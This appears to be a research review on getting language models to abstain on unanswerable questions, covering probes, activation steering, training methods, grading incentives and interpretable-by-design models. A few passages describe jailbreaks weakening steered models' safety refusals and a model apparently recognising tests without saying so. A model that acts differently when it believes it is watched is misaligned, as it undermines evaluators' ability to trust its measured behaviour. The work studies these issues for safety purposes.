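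Accuracy on answerable problems fell by at most 2.5 points, which suggests that the intervention rarely spoiled a correct solution. But accuracy would not show whether the model abstained on answerable problems it would otherwise have got wrong. Without a comparison in which every question comes with the stronger instruction from the start, it is also unclear how much of the gain depends on the probe.

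Even so, the experiment narrows the possible explanations. At the point where the probe triggered the intervention, the Llama model answered "I don't know" to 30% of the problems before the instruction and 78% after it. The instruction made abstaining the expected response and hinted that something was wrong, but it added no facts about the problem.

### Does the model use what the probe finds?

The gap may exist because the probe finds information that plays no part in the decision to answer, as may be the case for Aaliyan's abstention direction in Llama 3.1. The SelfAware experiment did not include steering, so it can't rule this out.

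*Recognition-Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) tested the explanation on problems that break a formal rule. Examples include computing cot(−540°), which is undefined, and applying a text operation to a number in Python. Models often answer these as if nothing were wrong. In 11 models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a difference-in-means direction separated impossible problems from matched solvable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94.

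Du and Hu then steered four models along this direction. Adding it should make a model treat solvable problems as invalid, and subtracting it should make the model answer impossible problems whose flaw it had pointed out. Both happened in Mistral 7B, in mathematics and in code, and the changes were 33 to 44 percentage points larger than those from random vectors. The other three models also responded in both directions on code, by 22 to 52 points. Steering was less reliable on mathematics, partly because steering strongly made the output break down.

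So these models can respond to the information, at least when somebody amplifies it. The result does not extend to passages that lack the evidence needed to answer a question. The four models almost never abstained on questions from SQuAD 2.0, so Du and Hu could not test whether subtracting the direction would remove abstentions. Adding the direction had a smaller effect, of 4 to 24 points.

Du and Hu attribute the models' mistakes to a "routing failure", in which a signal that the problem is impossible exists but does not reach the mechanism for declining. Part of their evidence is that the direction for impossibility is nearly perpendicular to the one for safety refusal, with an average cosine of 0.09. This is weak support because there is little reason to expect a model to handle an undefined cotangent through safety refusal. The figure also depends on first removing the 100 directions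 along which activations for solvable problems vary most. Without that step, the average is 0.24 and one value reaches 0.78.

In a more relevant comparison, Du and Hu used only impossible problems. They subtracted the average activation for problems that a model answered anyway from the average for problems whose flaw it pointed out. The resulting direction had an average cosine of 0.40 with the direction for impossibility. Xiros and colleagues' probe for whether a problem is solvable overlapped to a similar degree with their probe for whether the model treats it as solvable. Recognizing that a problem is impossible and acting on that recognition therefore appear to be related but distinct in the activations.

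### Medical hazards that a model misses

If a model has the right information but doesn't act on it, changing its activations might correct the mistake. Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tried this on medical triage in *Interpretability without actionability*. Like abstention, triage raises the question of how to turn internal information into behaviour. They gave 400 patient messages and case descriptions to Qwen 2.5 7B, and 144 of these contained a hazard such as a dangerous drug interaction. The model flagged 65 of the hazards (45%), while a probe separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUROC of 0.98.

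The gap is probably much smaller than these figures suggest. A hazard counted as detected only if the reply contained certain phrases, such as "call your doctor", so replies that advised contacting "the patient's healthcare provider" did not count. With a better list of phrases, the model's detection rate rises to 73%.

The probe probably also relied partly on writing style. A physician wrote 92% of the hazardous cases, while 73% of the harmless ones were real patient messages, so a classifier that only recognized the source would reach an AUROC of about 0.83. The probe already reached 0.96 at the first layer, where the model has done little processing.

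The attempts at correction are more informative. Basu and colleagues tested several methods on Qwen and on Steerling-8B, a model that passes its computation through a layer of named concepts. In each case they counted how many missed hazards the model now flagged and how many correct detections it lost:

| Method | Misses corrected | Detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling, hazard concepts switched off | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
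| Steerling, random concepts switched off | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen, sparse autoencoder features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 22, strength 5 | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen, direction added at layer 23, strength 10 | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |
| Qwen, random direction, strength 5 | 3 of 79 | 9 of 65 |

Only the two interventions that added a direction helped. Both add the difference between average activations for detected and missed hazards, at adjacent layers, though Basu and colleagues present them as separate methods. At strength 1, neither produced a net gain. The best result still left 76% of the misses uncorrected. These counts cover only hazards, so the steered model may also have flagged more harmless messages.

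The complete lack of effect from the autoencoder features is surprising, because replacing activations with an imperfect reconstruction usually alters at least some replies. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but the intervention may not have worked as intended. They also trained the autoencoder on only 400 cases, and it used an average of 1,455 active features per token, which is far from sparse.

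These results show that a direction that predicts a mistake may correct only a minority of such mistakes, though they don't establish a general limit on correcting models through their activations. The direction that Basu and colleagues added had a cosine of 0.50 with the direction separating hazardous from harmless cases, which is another example of partial overlap between the directions for recognition and action.

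### Is the signal too weak?

A model may use its internal signal that a question is unanswerable but give it too little weight to overcome a tendency to answer. If so, the signal should be weaker on the unanswerable questions that the model answers than on those it declines.

The reasoning models fit this prediction. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* found that their confidence in "I don't know" at the interruption points was lower in cases that ended in a hallucinated answer or fixation than in cases that ended in correct abstention. The models also gave that reply less often along the way in the cases where they failed to abstain.

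On SelfAware, however, a stronger signal did not make Llama more likely to abstain. The unanswerable questions it answered lay slightly further towards the unanswerable end of the direction than the ones it declined, with average projections of 1.82 and 1.47 on that side of zero. Perhaps the direction partly measures how philosophical a question sounds, and Llama tends to discuss such questions rather than decline them.

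Du and Hu's steering results suggest that the connection between registering a question as unanswerable and abstaining is weak rather than missing. On code problems, they added the direction to Mistral 7B at four strengths, each double the last. The model began to treat 2.1%, 2.1%, 12.5% and 35.4% of solvable problems as invalid. Small additions had little effect, as would be expected if the signal had to outweigh a strong tendency to answer.

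That tendency probably comes more from later training than from a lack of information. Du and Hu also tested six base models and found that the direction for impossibility already separated the mathematics problems, with an average AUROC of about 0.98. Later training therefore didn't need to create this signal, but it could determine how the model used it.

### Grading that rewards guessing

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that developers train and select models in ways that favour guessing. When a correct answer earns one point and anything else earns zero, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Nine of the ten influential benchmarks they examined used this kind of grading, and the tenth gave partial credit for abstaining.

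They propose stating a confidence threshold t in each question and deducting t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer. A guess then has an expected score of

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

This is positive only if p is above t. With a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. The expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 at 80% confidence and 0.6 − 0.4 × 3 = −0.6 at 60% confidence, so the model should abstain in the second case.

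The argument applies most directly to hard questions that have answers, because it assumes that some response would earn the point. If a question has no answer and the grader accepts none, a guess scores zero, the same as abstaining, so grading favors neither. A habit of guessing learned on answerable questions could still carry over to unanswerable ones, especially if training includes few of them.

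Kalai and colleagues also show mathematically that training a model to predict text produces errors even if the text contains none. A well-calibrated base model's error rate should be at least about twice the rate at which it misclassifies statements as valid or invalid. For instance, if 20% of the birthdays in its training text appear only once, it should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. This result explains mistakes that a model cannot detect. It does much less to explain why a model answers impossible problems that its activations already distinguish from solvable ones, where the argument about grading is more relevant.

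A later version of the work, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), tested four leading models of late 2025 on 4,326 factual questions, deducting one point for each wrong answer. When the researchers told the models about the scoring, describing it in an equivalent form that gave half credit for abstaining, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 improved less. These models could therefore abstain more usefully than they did by default.

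The same experiment shows how ordinary grading can discourage a useful safeguard. Each model answered twice and abstained if the two answers disagreed. When scoring wasn't mentioned, this safeguard cut GPT-5's accuracy from 49% to 42%, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. With a one-point penalty for errors, the safeguard raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28.

Telling the models the stakes did not fully solve the problem. When a wrong answer lost 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by abstaining on every question. They were either overconfident or unable to adjust their answers enough to follow the instructions.

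This evidence doesn't directly show that grading causes models to answer questions they register as unanswerable. Showing that would require training copies of the same model under different scoring rules and comparing how strongly the same internal signal affects abstention. Pan and colleagues successfully trained a small model with a penalty for wrong answers, which makes the explanation more plausible. The explanation also fits the evidence from activations. Rewarding only correct answers does little to teach a model to decline when it registers a question as unanswerable.

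## Can steering make a model abstain only when it should?

Useful steering would make a model decline the unanswerable questions it now answers without changing its other replies. Adding a fixed multiple of an abstention direction does not do this. In experiments by Lavi and colleagues and by Lim and colleagues, large multiples also made models decline most answerable questions.

One remedy is to scale the push for each question by the model's own signal that the question is unanswerable. Researchers call this scaling factor a gate. Suppose that a model declines when a total exceeds 1. Each question starts with some leaning towards declining, and the gate is a separate signal between 0 and 1. The numbers are invented:

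| Question | Leaning | Gate | Total, fixed push of 1 | Total, gated push of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answerable, easy | 0.1 | 0.1 | 1.1, declines | 0.2, answers |
| Answerable, obscure | 0.6 | 0.1 | 1.6, declines | 0.7, answers |
| Unanswerable, looks ordinary | 0.2 | 0.9 | 1.2, declines | 1.1, declines |
| Unanswerable, obvious flaw | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1.7, declines | 1.6, declines |

A weaker fixed push doesn't solve the problem, because the ordinary-looking unanswerable question needs a push of more than 0.8, and a push that strong also makes the model decline the obscure answerable one. The gate helps because it adds information that the model's leaning lacks. If the leaning already ranked the questions correctly, a well-chosen fixed push would be enough.

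The gate fails when its signal is wrong. If the obscure answerable question had a gate of 0.9 and the ordinary-looking unanswerable one a gate of 0.1, their totals would be 1.5 and 0.3, and the model would decline the first and answer the second. This could easily happen on an unfamiliar dataset. Lavi and colleagues' SQuAD direction, with its original threshold, flagged most of MuSiQue's answerable questions, so a gate based on it would have pushed the model to decline them.

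### Conditional steering

Gated steering began with safety refusal. Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, presented at the ICLR conference in 2025, use one direction to detect a kind of prompt and another to cause refusal. The general form is

h → h + α × g(h) × v

where h is the activation, v the direction that causes refusal, α the strength and g(h) the gate. Fixed steering sets g to 1 for every prompt. Lee and colleagues set it to 1 or 0, depending on whether the similarity between the activation and the detecting direction passes a threshold.

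In the published figures for three models, refusals of harmful prompts rose from 19–53% to 83–91%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose by at most 2.2 points. Fixed steering increased refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts.

Steering is probably harder to limit to unanswerable questions than to harmful prompts. Lee and colleagues used harmful and harmless prompts that differ in topic. When they restricted a model to one category of request, the restriction worked better for categories with more distinct topics. But an unanswerable question may have the same topic as an answerable one.

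*GAPS* (Fereidouni, Sajjad and colleagues, 2026) adds finer gates, one for each number in an activation, so that steering changes only the numbers that currently indicate the unwanted behaviour. In Gemma 3 with 4 billion parameters, an existing gate that varies between 0 and 1 cut toxic continuations from 6.5% to 3.5%. Adding the finer gates cut them to 0.5%, under the same limit on lost ability. The paper tests the method on toxicity and on removing topics, but not on abstention.

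### Side effects that ordinary tests miss

Steering can succeed at its main task and still damage something else. Goyal and Daumé, in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff*, propose three checks:

- General abilities. Does the model still write fluently and do well on unrelated tests?
- Related behaviour. Does the steering leave alone the behaviour closest to its target?
- Robustness. Does that related behaviour also survive when the prompts change?

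They applied the checks to five steering methods in four models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The steering was meant to reduce mistaken safety refusals, such as refusing to explain how to make a realistic prop knife for a play, while preserving the related behaviour of refusing harmful requests.

The first two checks mostly went well. Steering Llama 3.1 with a difference-in-means direction raised its compliance with harmless but alarming requests from 84% to 92%, and lowered its safety score on harmful requests only from 0.97 to 0.93. But when Goyal and Daumé put jailbreaks (text designed to get around a model's safeguards) before the harmful requests, steering lowered the score from 0.55 to 0.27. Every method made every model less safe against jailbreaks, even though they had adapted the methods to preserve safety.

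Goyal and Daumé found a likely reason. A jailbreak moves the activations of a harmful request close to those of harmless ones, so steering towards compliance affects that request too. A gate based on the same activations would probably also treat the disguised request as harmless.

This experiment reduced refusals instead of increasing abstention, but the same checks apply to methods for improving abstention. Such a method should work on kinds of questions its developers did not use to build it, rarely cause over-abstention, and leave other abilities and safety refusals intact.

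### Gated steering with images and text

Hasanov, Renzulli and colleagues (2026), in *Dr. No*, apply a gate to abstention itself. Their main experiments use LLaVA 1.6, a 7-billion-parameter model that takes images and text. They find the features to steer as follows:

1. Start with 5,000 answerable questions about images. Make four unanswerable versions of each by swapping the image, asking about an absent object, adding a false premise or removing the correct option.
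2. Give the model each question in multiple-choice form, with "Unanswerable" as one option. Keep only the questions it gets right.
3. At the last token of the prompt, record the features of a sparse autoencoder. Rank them by how much more active they are on the unanswerable questions than on the answerable ones, and by how well each separates the two groups.
4. Select the three features most associated with abstaining and the three most associated with answering.

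Steering adds the directions of the abstention features and subtracts those of the answering features, at every position in the prompt. The gate depends on u, the average activity of the three abstention features at the last token:

g = 1 / (1 + e^(−(u − τ)/T))

Here τ is halfway between the average u for unanswerable questions and the average for answerable ones, and T is a quarter of the distance between those averages. A typical unanswerable question therefore has (u − τ)/T = 2 and receives 88% of the push. The gate never closes completely, so a typical answerable question, with a value of −2, still receives 12%.

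Step 2 keeps only the unanswerable questions on which the model already abstains, so the features may partly represent the choice of "Unanswerable" rather than the missing evidence. If so, the gate would strengthen an existing inclination to abstain and help less on the questions that most need correction, where the model answers and has no such inclination.

These are the results on UNK-VQA, a set of answerable and unanswerable questions about images. The harmonic mean combines the two rates as F1 combines precision and recall.

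| Method | Right on answerable | Abstains on unanswerable | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 37.5% | 33.2% | 35.2% |
| Prompt asking for abstention | 6.1% | 93.8% | 11.5% |
| Fixed bonus of 1 for "Unanswerable" | 31.2% | 43.3% | 36.3% |
| Fixed bonus of 2 for "Unanswerable" | 29.4% | 53.8% | 38.0% |
| Gated steering | 31.5% | 50.3% | 38.7% |

Gated steering increased abstention by 17 points but reduced correct answers by 6 points, about a sixth of the model's original total. The prompt was far less selective. Replacing the selected features with random ones gave a harmonic mean of only 35.6%, so the choice of features matters.

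The benefit of the gate itself is less clear, because Hasanov and colleagues don't report results for the same steering without the gate. The closest comparison is the fixed bonus, which raises the score of the "Unanswerable" option by the same amount for every question. Their main comparison uses a bonus of 1, chosen on separate data, but a bonus of 2 comes within 0.7 points of gated steering. The comparison with a bonus of 2 slightly favours the bonus, because choosing 2 requires looking at the test results.

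Gated steering had a larger advantage on MM-UPD, which pairs each solvable problem with an unsolvable version and gives credit only if the model handles both correctly. It raised the average score from 38.4% to 44.4%, while the best fixed bonus reached 41.4%. Accuracy on the solvable problems fell by only about 1 point. The abstention prompt scored higher, at 46.8%, but lowered accuracy on the solvable problems by 5 to 13 points. Using the prompt and steering together raised the score to 49.2%.

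Steering fell furthest behind other methods on problems where the correct option was missing. It raised the score on these problems from 24.6% to 30.2%, while rejecting answers to which the model gave a low probability reached 41.3%. Steering lagged even though the questions used to find the features included this kind of problem. The features seem to respond to a mismatch between image, question and options, but in these problems the image and question fit together.

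Hasanov and colleagues also tested the method on text alone, using the 2-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 and features found on unanswerable mathematics problems. On other mathematics datasets, abstention rose from 71.0% to 88.2%, while accuracy on answerable problems fell from 71.3% to 69.2%. On MuSiQue, the harmonic mean fell slightly, from 61.1% to 59.9%. The method transferred to new mathematics problems but not to passages with missing evidence. Besides abstention, they tested only how well the model answered the answerable questions in these datasets.

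The wording of the abstention option also matters. Hasanov and colleagues report similar gains from steering on UNK-VQA with three wordings, but their accuracies for "The image does not provide enough information" don't match the harmonic means beside them. Recalculated from those accuracies, the harmonic mean falls from 38.4% without steering to 36.4% with it. If the accuracies are correct, rewording the option helped about as much as steering did.

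### Training the push into the weights

A gate has to run every time someone uses the model. In work at Meta, Yang, Qiu and colleagues (2025) instead train one layer to produce the steered activations by itself (*Hallucination Reduction with CASAL*).

They first sample ten answers to each question. A question counts as known if at least seven are right and as unknown if at least seven are wrong, and they discard the rest. The direction v is the average activation on unknown questions minus the average on known ones. Each original activation a then gets a target:

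- a + αv for an unknown question, which moves it towards abstention;
- a − αv for a known question, which moves it towards answering.

Training adjusts part of a single layer to minimize the squared distance between its output and these targets. With α = 1, matching every target exactly would triple the distance between the two averages, whereas a fixed push leaves it unchanged. The layer has to move its outputs for known and unknown questions in opposite directions, so the gate in effect becomes part of the weights.

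Training on 640 examples reduced wrong answers to unknown questions at least as much as two standard training methods did with 12,800 examples. The table shows results on questions not used in training. The first two rows are for a text model. Yang and colleagues trained and tested a separate model on WorldCuisines, a set of questions about pictures of food.

| Test questions | Attempts unknown questions | Declines known questions | Accuracy on known questions |
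|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, new group | 74.4% to 23.4% | 18.2% to 19.1% | 91.1% to 84.3% |
| TriviaQA, web sources | 50.7% to 32.4% | 7.9% to 11.7% | 95.8% to 90.1% |
| WorldCuisines | 72.4% to 33.3% | 13.9% to 25.4% | 76.7% to 90.4% |

The accuracy column understates how much the text model's performance dropped. Several pairs of accuracy and decline rates add up to more than 100%, so accuracy presumably excludes questions the model declined. If so, the share of all known questions answered correctly fell from about 75% to 68% on PopQA and from 88% to 80% on TriviaQA. It stayed at about 66% to 67% on WorldCuisines because higher accuracy offset the extra over-abstention.

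Yang and colleagues' method changed scores on tests of general knowledge, mathematics and science by half a point or less, and slightly raised a score for conversation. They also compared it with adding the direction while the model runs. Fixed steering at a late layer cut accuracy on known questions from about 90% to 10%, whereas training at the middle layers kept it above roughly 70%. However, the late layer was a poor choice for steering, and they did not compare their method with gated steering.

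The evidence on unfamiliar questions is limited. After training on TriviaQA, the model tried to answer only 11.7% of unknown questions in a separate dataset about people, films, cities and songs. Yang and colleagues give a starting rate of 50.7%, but that figure and the starting accuracy are identical to those for TriviaQA's web questions. This suggests a copying error, so the size of the improvement is uncertain. All the datasets test whether the model abstains when it doesn't know a short fact, so they don't show whether the method helps with false premises or passages that lack the answer.

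### Training on one unanswerable problem

*AbstentionOPSD* describes a method that needs no known answers or labels. Its training problem begins "After 16 minutes, that price drops to $0.2 per minute". The task is to find the cost of a 36-minute call, but the problem doesn't include the price for the first 16 minutes.

The method uses two copies of a reasoning model. One copy stays fixed and has an instruction to answer if the information is sufficient and otherwise abstain. The other copy has no instruction, and training changes it to behave more like the instructed copy:

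1. The copy without the instruction writes 32 replies to the problem.
2. At every token of those replies, the researchers compare the two copies' probabilities for the next token.
3. They adjust the copy without the instruction to reduce the difference.
4. They repeat this ten times.

They measure the difference by the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum of p × log(p/q) over all possible next tokens, where p is the probability from the copy in training and q the probability from the instructed copy. Suppose the model can only guess the missing price or stop. If the copy in training guesses with probability 0.8 and the instructed copy with probability 0.3, the divergence is 0.8 × log(0.8/0.3) + 0.2 × log(0.2/0.7), or about 0.53. The divergence is zero where the copies agree. The instruction barely changes how the model handles solvable problems, so they contribute little to training.

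The researchers tested three Qwen3 models on 404 unanswerable and 340 answerable problems:

| Model | Abstains on unanswerable, before | With the instruction | After training | Right on answerable, before | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 53.5% | 69.6% | 64.1% | 84.7% | 83.8% |
| Qwen3-4B | 47.0% | 74.8% | 86.1% | 90.6% | 87.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 47.8% | 78.7% | 85.9% | 92.1% | 89.1% |

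Over-abstention rose from zero to 3.2% in Qwen3-4B and 2.6% in the largest model. Qwen3-4B gained about 11 points of abstention for every point of correct answers it lost. That ratio was about 3 for gated steering on UNK-VQA and about 8 for Yang and colleagues' method on PopQA. The tests differ too much to rank the methods, and Qwen3 had an advantage because it often wrote in its reasoning that something was missing.

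Training mainly changed what Qwen3-4B did after its reasoning identified the flaw in a problem. It still gave an answer in 43% of those cases before training and in 4.5% afterwards. A probe fitted to the original model separated solvable from unsolvable problems equally well before and after training, with an AUROC of about 0.96. This supports the view that the original model already had the information but gave it too little weight.

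The training problem has to lack necessary information. The gain in abstention disappeared when the researchers restored the sentence that gives the first price. Five short problems without numbers raised abstention to 77% on average, so the problem doesn't need to involve mathematics. But not every unanswerable problem works, and two on which the copies barely disagreed had almost no effect. The telephone problem did better than all six alternatives that the researchers selected by level of disagreement, so its results are better than a typical example would give.

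Abstention also improved on history and graduate-level science, so the model learned more than how to handle arithmetic. However, the tests cover new subjects more than new kinds of question, because they focus on missing information and have no separate sets for false premises or invented entities. The researchers also found that longer training increased over-abstention on difficult science questions, where not knowing the answer can resemble not being given enough information. Some of those abstentions may be sensible if the model would otherwise have guessed.

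### What the gradient cosine shows about safety

A gradient is the list of parameter changes that would raise a training loss fastest, and training moves the parameters the opposite way. The near-zero cosine that *AbstentionOPSD* reports compares the gradient for the telephone problem with the gradient for training on safety refusals, both in Qwen3-4B. A small step of size η along the abstention gradient changes the safety loss by approximately

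−η × (length of abstention gradient) × (length of safety gradient) × cosine

A cosine near zero means that the first small step should leave safety refusal almost unchanged. Ten full-sized updates may still change it, because the gradients change during training. The cosine also concerns parameters, not activations, so it doesn't contradict Lim and colleagues' finding that steering against abstention weakened safety refusals.

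Gradient cosines can also fail to predict behaviour. The gradient for the solvable version of the telephone problem had a cosine of 0.52 with the average gradient for other unanswerable problems, yet training on that version did not increase abstention. The direct test of refusals was small, and the rise it found for harmful requests was three more refusals out of 64. The researchers also didn't test jailbreaks, where Goyal and Daumé found most of the damage from steering.

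## What would make a model interpretable by design?

Researchers had to search for abstention directions because developers trained the models without specifying where the model should represent each concept. This search can find a direction that the model doesn't use, or one that also reflects the length or topic of the question. A developer could instead decide before training which parts of the model an explanation will refer to, and make the output depend on those parts.

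### Rudin's case against explaining black boxes

The best-known argument for this approach comes from Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. It concerns models that inform decisions such as bail, parole and medical treatment. A black box is a model that is too complicated for people to follow, or one whose owner keeps it secret. Researchers often try to explain a black box by fitting a second, simpler model to its outputs. Rudin objects that:

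1. If the second model always matched the black box, nobody would need the black box.
2. A useful explanation of this kind must therefore differ from the black box somewhere. If the two agree on 90% of cases, the explanation is wrong about the other 10%.
3. Even a second model with the same outputs may base them on different information.

Rudin illustrates the third point with COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. The news organization ProPublica fitted a simple model to COMPAS scores. That model depended on race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS did too. But age and criminal history correlate with race, so a tool that used only those could produce the same pattern.

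As an alternative, Rudin presents a complete model that a learning algorithm produced from data:

1. If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

The algorithm looks for the list of rules that minimizes

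share of training cases misclassified + λ × number of rules

With λ = 0.01, it adds a rule only if the rule reduces the error rate by at least one percentage point. On data from Broward County in Florida, these rules had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which needs more than 130 pieces of information about each person. Long forms are also likely to contain mistakes. If each of 130 entries has a 1% chance of a typing error, about 73% of forms (1 − 0.99¹³⁰) contain at least one.

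Rudin also argues that readable models can end up more accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the models helped the team find mistakes in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions significantly.

COMPAS illustrates the problems of secrecy better than those of complexity, since Rudin notes that people could probably interpret it if its owner published it. The claim that simple models are just as accurate applies mainly to data whose columns already mean something, such as age or number of offences. The tokens of a sentence don't come as meaningful columns of this kind, and no known short list of rules predicts the next word as well as a language model does.

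The first two objections also don't apply to most of the research on abstention. In a steering experiment, researchers change the original model and observe what happens, so they don't rely on an imitation that could differ from it. The third objection applies more directly, because a probe can also rely on information that the model ignores.

### The argument applied to language models

Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) make a version of the argument for large networks in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*. They work at Guide Labs, a company that builds such models. They point out that ordinary training rewards a model only for its predictions, so it doesn't push the model's internal parts to match ideas that people recognize. They conclude that post-hoc methods may work in particular cases but can't guarantee a correct explanation.

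Madsen and colleagues cite experiments in which probes, classifiers trained on a model's representations, accurately recovered linguistic information even when those representations were randomized. A probe's accuracy may therefore depend more on what the probe can learn than on what the model computes.

Another problem with sparse autoencoders is that their features depend partly on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. Autoencoders with about 131,000 features, trained on one feed-forward network in Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features between runs. If the features were the model's own units of computation, separate runs should find mostly the same ones.

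But the instability matters less than that figure suggests. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) found that the features that recur across runs carry most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable features have little effect individually and mostly respond to rare surface details of the text. Together, they often describe the same small region of activation space in different ways.

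A two-dimensional example shows how this can happen. Suppose one run finds the features (1, 0) and (0, 1), and another finds (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6). The first run writes the activation (1, 2) as 1 and 2 units of its features, and the second writes it as 2.2 and 0.4 units of its features. Both reconstruct the activation exactly. No feature in one run closely matches a feature in the other, but both pairs span the same plane. A researcher could therefore trust the plane while doubting the names given to individual features.

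A third difficulty, which would remain even if explanations were perfect, is that two equally accurate models can work differently. Suppose that every spam message in a dataset contains both a link and the word "free", and that no other message contains either. One spam filter may rely on the link and another on the word. They make identical predictions on this data, but a correct explanation of one would be wrong for the other.

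This is a reason not to assume that an explanation still holds after a model is retrained, but it isn't a flaw in explaining a single model. Madsen and colleagues therefore use the same list of concepts for every model they train. That makes the explanations easier to compare, but two models could still give the same concepts different weights, just as the two spam filters would if "link" and "free" were both on the list.

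### What post-hoc methods can do

Researchers can apply post-hoc methods to the strongest existing models, which is a large practical advantage. Most designs for interpretability require training a new model, and Steerling-8B, the language model Guide Labs built around named concepts, is far smaller than the leading systems.

Researchers can also test post-hoc explanations by intervention. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, describe a method developed at Anthropic that turns activations into sentences. It uses two copies of the model under study:

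1. The first copy receives an activation and writes a description of it in words.
2. The second copy receives only the description and tries to reconstruct the activation.
3. Training rewards both copies for making the reconstruction close to the original.

Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to look for signs that the model believed it was being tested without saying so. According to *AI Safety at the Frontier*'s paper highlights of May and June, this belief appeared in descriptions in more than 5% of cases on 10 of 16 evaluations. On seven of those ten, the model never expressed it in its replies. The rate on ordinary conversations was 4%, so a rate just above 5% would be weak evidence. Stronger evidence is that the rate changed as predicted when the researchers steered the model's awareness of being tested or made the tests more realistic.

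Because training rewards accurate reconstruction rather than true descriptions, the two copies could in principle come to use wording that helps the second copy but misleads a human reader. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore checked their main findings with other methods.

The long-term aim of Anthropic's interpretability team had been to break models down into understandable components and describe how they interact. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that a complete account has proved difficult, while translating internal activity into text is proving tractable. The team now favours work that could improve safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the text may miss more. The team does not yet consider its tools reliable enough to be the main safeguard.

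Google DeepMind's team had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) describes the team's move away from ambitious reverse-engineering towards methods that solve particular problems. Both decisions support the claim that ordinary models are hard to explain completely, but neither team concluded that developers should replace them with interpretable ones.

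Some researchers also dispute the premise that ordinary training leaves a model's parts unreadable. Cammarata (2026), in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, reports preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B in which about 90% of neurons had one main job and only 2% to 4% remained unexplained. These neurons are single units of the model's feed-forward networks, so they are already part of its computation. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, presents the claim as a working hypothesis and notes that the figures depend on how one treats weak activity and what counts as one job.

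Experiments with neurons give the idea some practical support. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons in openly available models by reading what activates them and what they add to the output. These neurons detected harmful text better than keyword search, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Adjusting them steered the models about as well as trained methods did. If these results hold up, developers may need special designs less often. But knowing what each neuron does wouldn't explain how thousands of them produce an answer together.

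### Five conditions for an interpretable model

A model is interpretable by design only if the parts named in an explanation are used to compute the output from the input. Rudin's rules meet this requirement because applying them is the whole computation. Designers of language models have tried to meet it by passing predictions through named concepts, removing most of the connections between a model's parts, or comparing inputs with stored examples.

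Madsen and colleagues turn this requirement into a definition with five conditions. Suppose a model is choosing the next word after "The referee awarded a". Its score for "penalty" is 3.0, the sum of 2.0 from a concept named "football", 0.5 from one named "law" and 0.5 from a residual, the part that no named concept covers.

1. Nativeness. The named parts help to produce the output. The football value does, because it is one of the numbers in the sum. A separate probe that detects football fails this condition, because the model would give the same output without it.
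2. Agreement. The explanation correctly predicts what a change will do. If somebody sets football to zero, the score should fall by 2.0, give or take a stated tolerance ξ. Explanations based on gradients can fail this. Suppose that a score rises with a feature's strength up to 1 and is flat after that. At a strength of 3 the gradient is zero, so the explanation predicts that removing the feature will have no effect. In fact the score falls from 1 to 0.
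3. Validity. Training has prepared the model for the change. To measure how much "referee" matters, a researcher could replace its vector with zeros, but a model that has never seen such an input may respond unpredictably. A model trained to fill in masked words can handle a mask in that position. Changes to a concept should likewise stay within the range that occurs in normal use. Adding a vector twice as long as a typical activation, as Ferrando and colleagues did, would generally fail this condition.
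4. Interpretation. The name accurately describes what the part represents. A "football" value that also encodes whether a text is about men or women fails.
5. Coverage. The named parts account for at least a stated share ζ of the output, and the explanation reports the rest. Here they account for 2.5 of 3.0, or 83%. If football and law contributed 0.1 each and the residual 2.8, the share would be 7%, and the explanation would be exact but almost useless.

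The first three conditions concern cause and effect, and the last two concern meaning. A model can meet one group without meeting the other. For example, the football value that also encodes gender may predict the effect of every intervention perfectly, but its name is still misleading.

The strictness of the definition depends on the two thresholds, because almost any model passes if ξ is large and ζ is small. The coverage share also depends on how one counts contributions that cancel out. If two concepts contribute +10 and −9 and the residual contributes 2, the concepts supply one third of the total score of 3. If one ignores the signs and adds the sizes, they supply 19 of 21, or about 90%. Anyone claiming that a model meets the definition therefore needs to give the thresholds and the method of counting.

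### The original concept bottleneck

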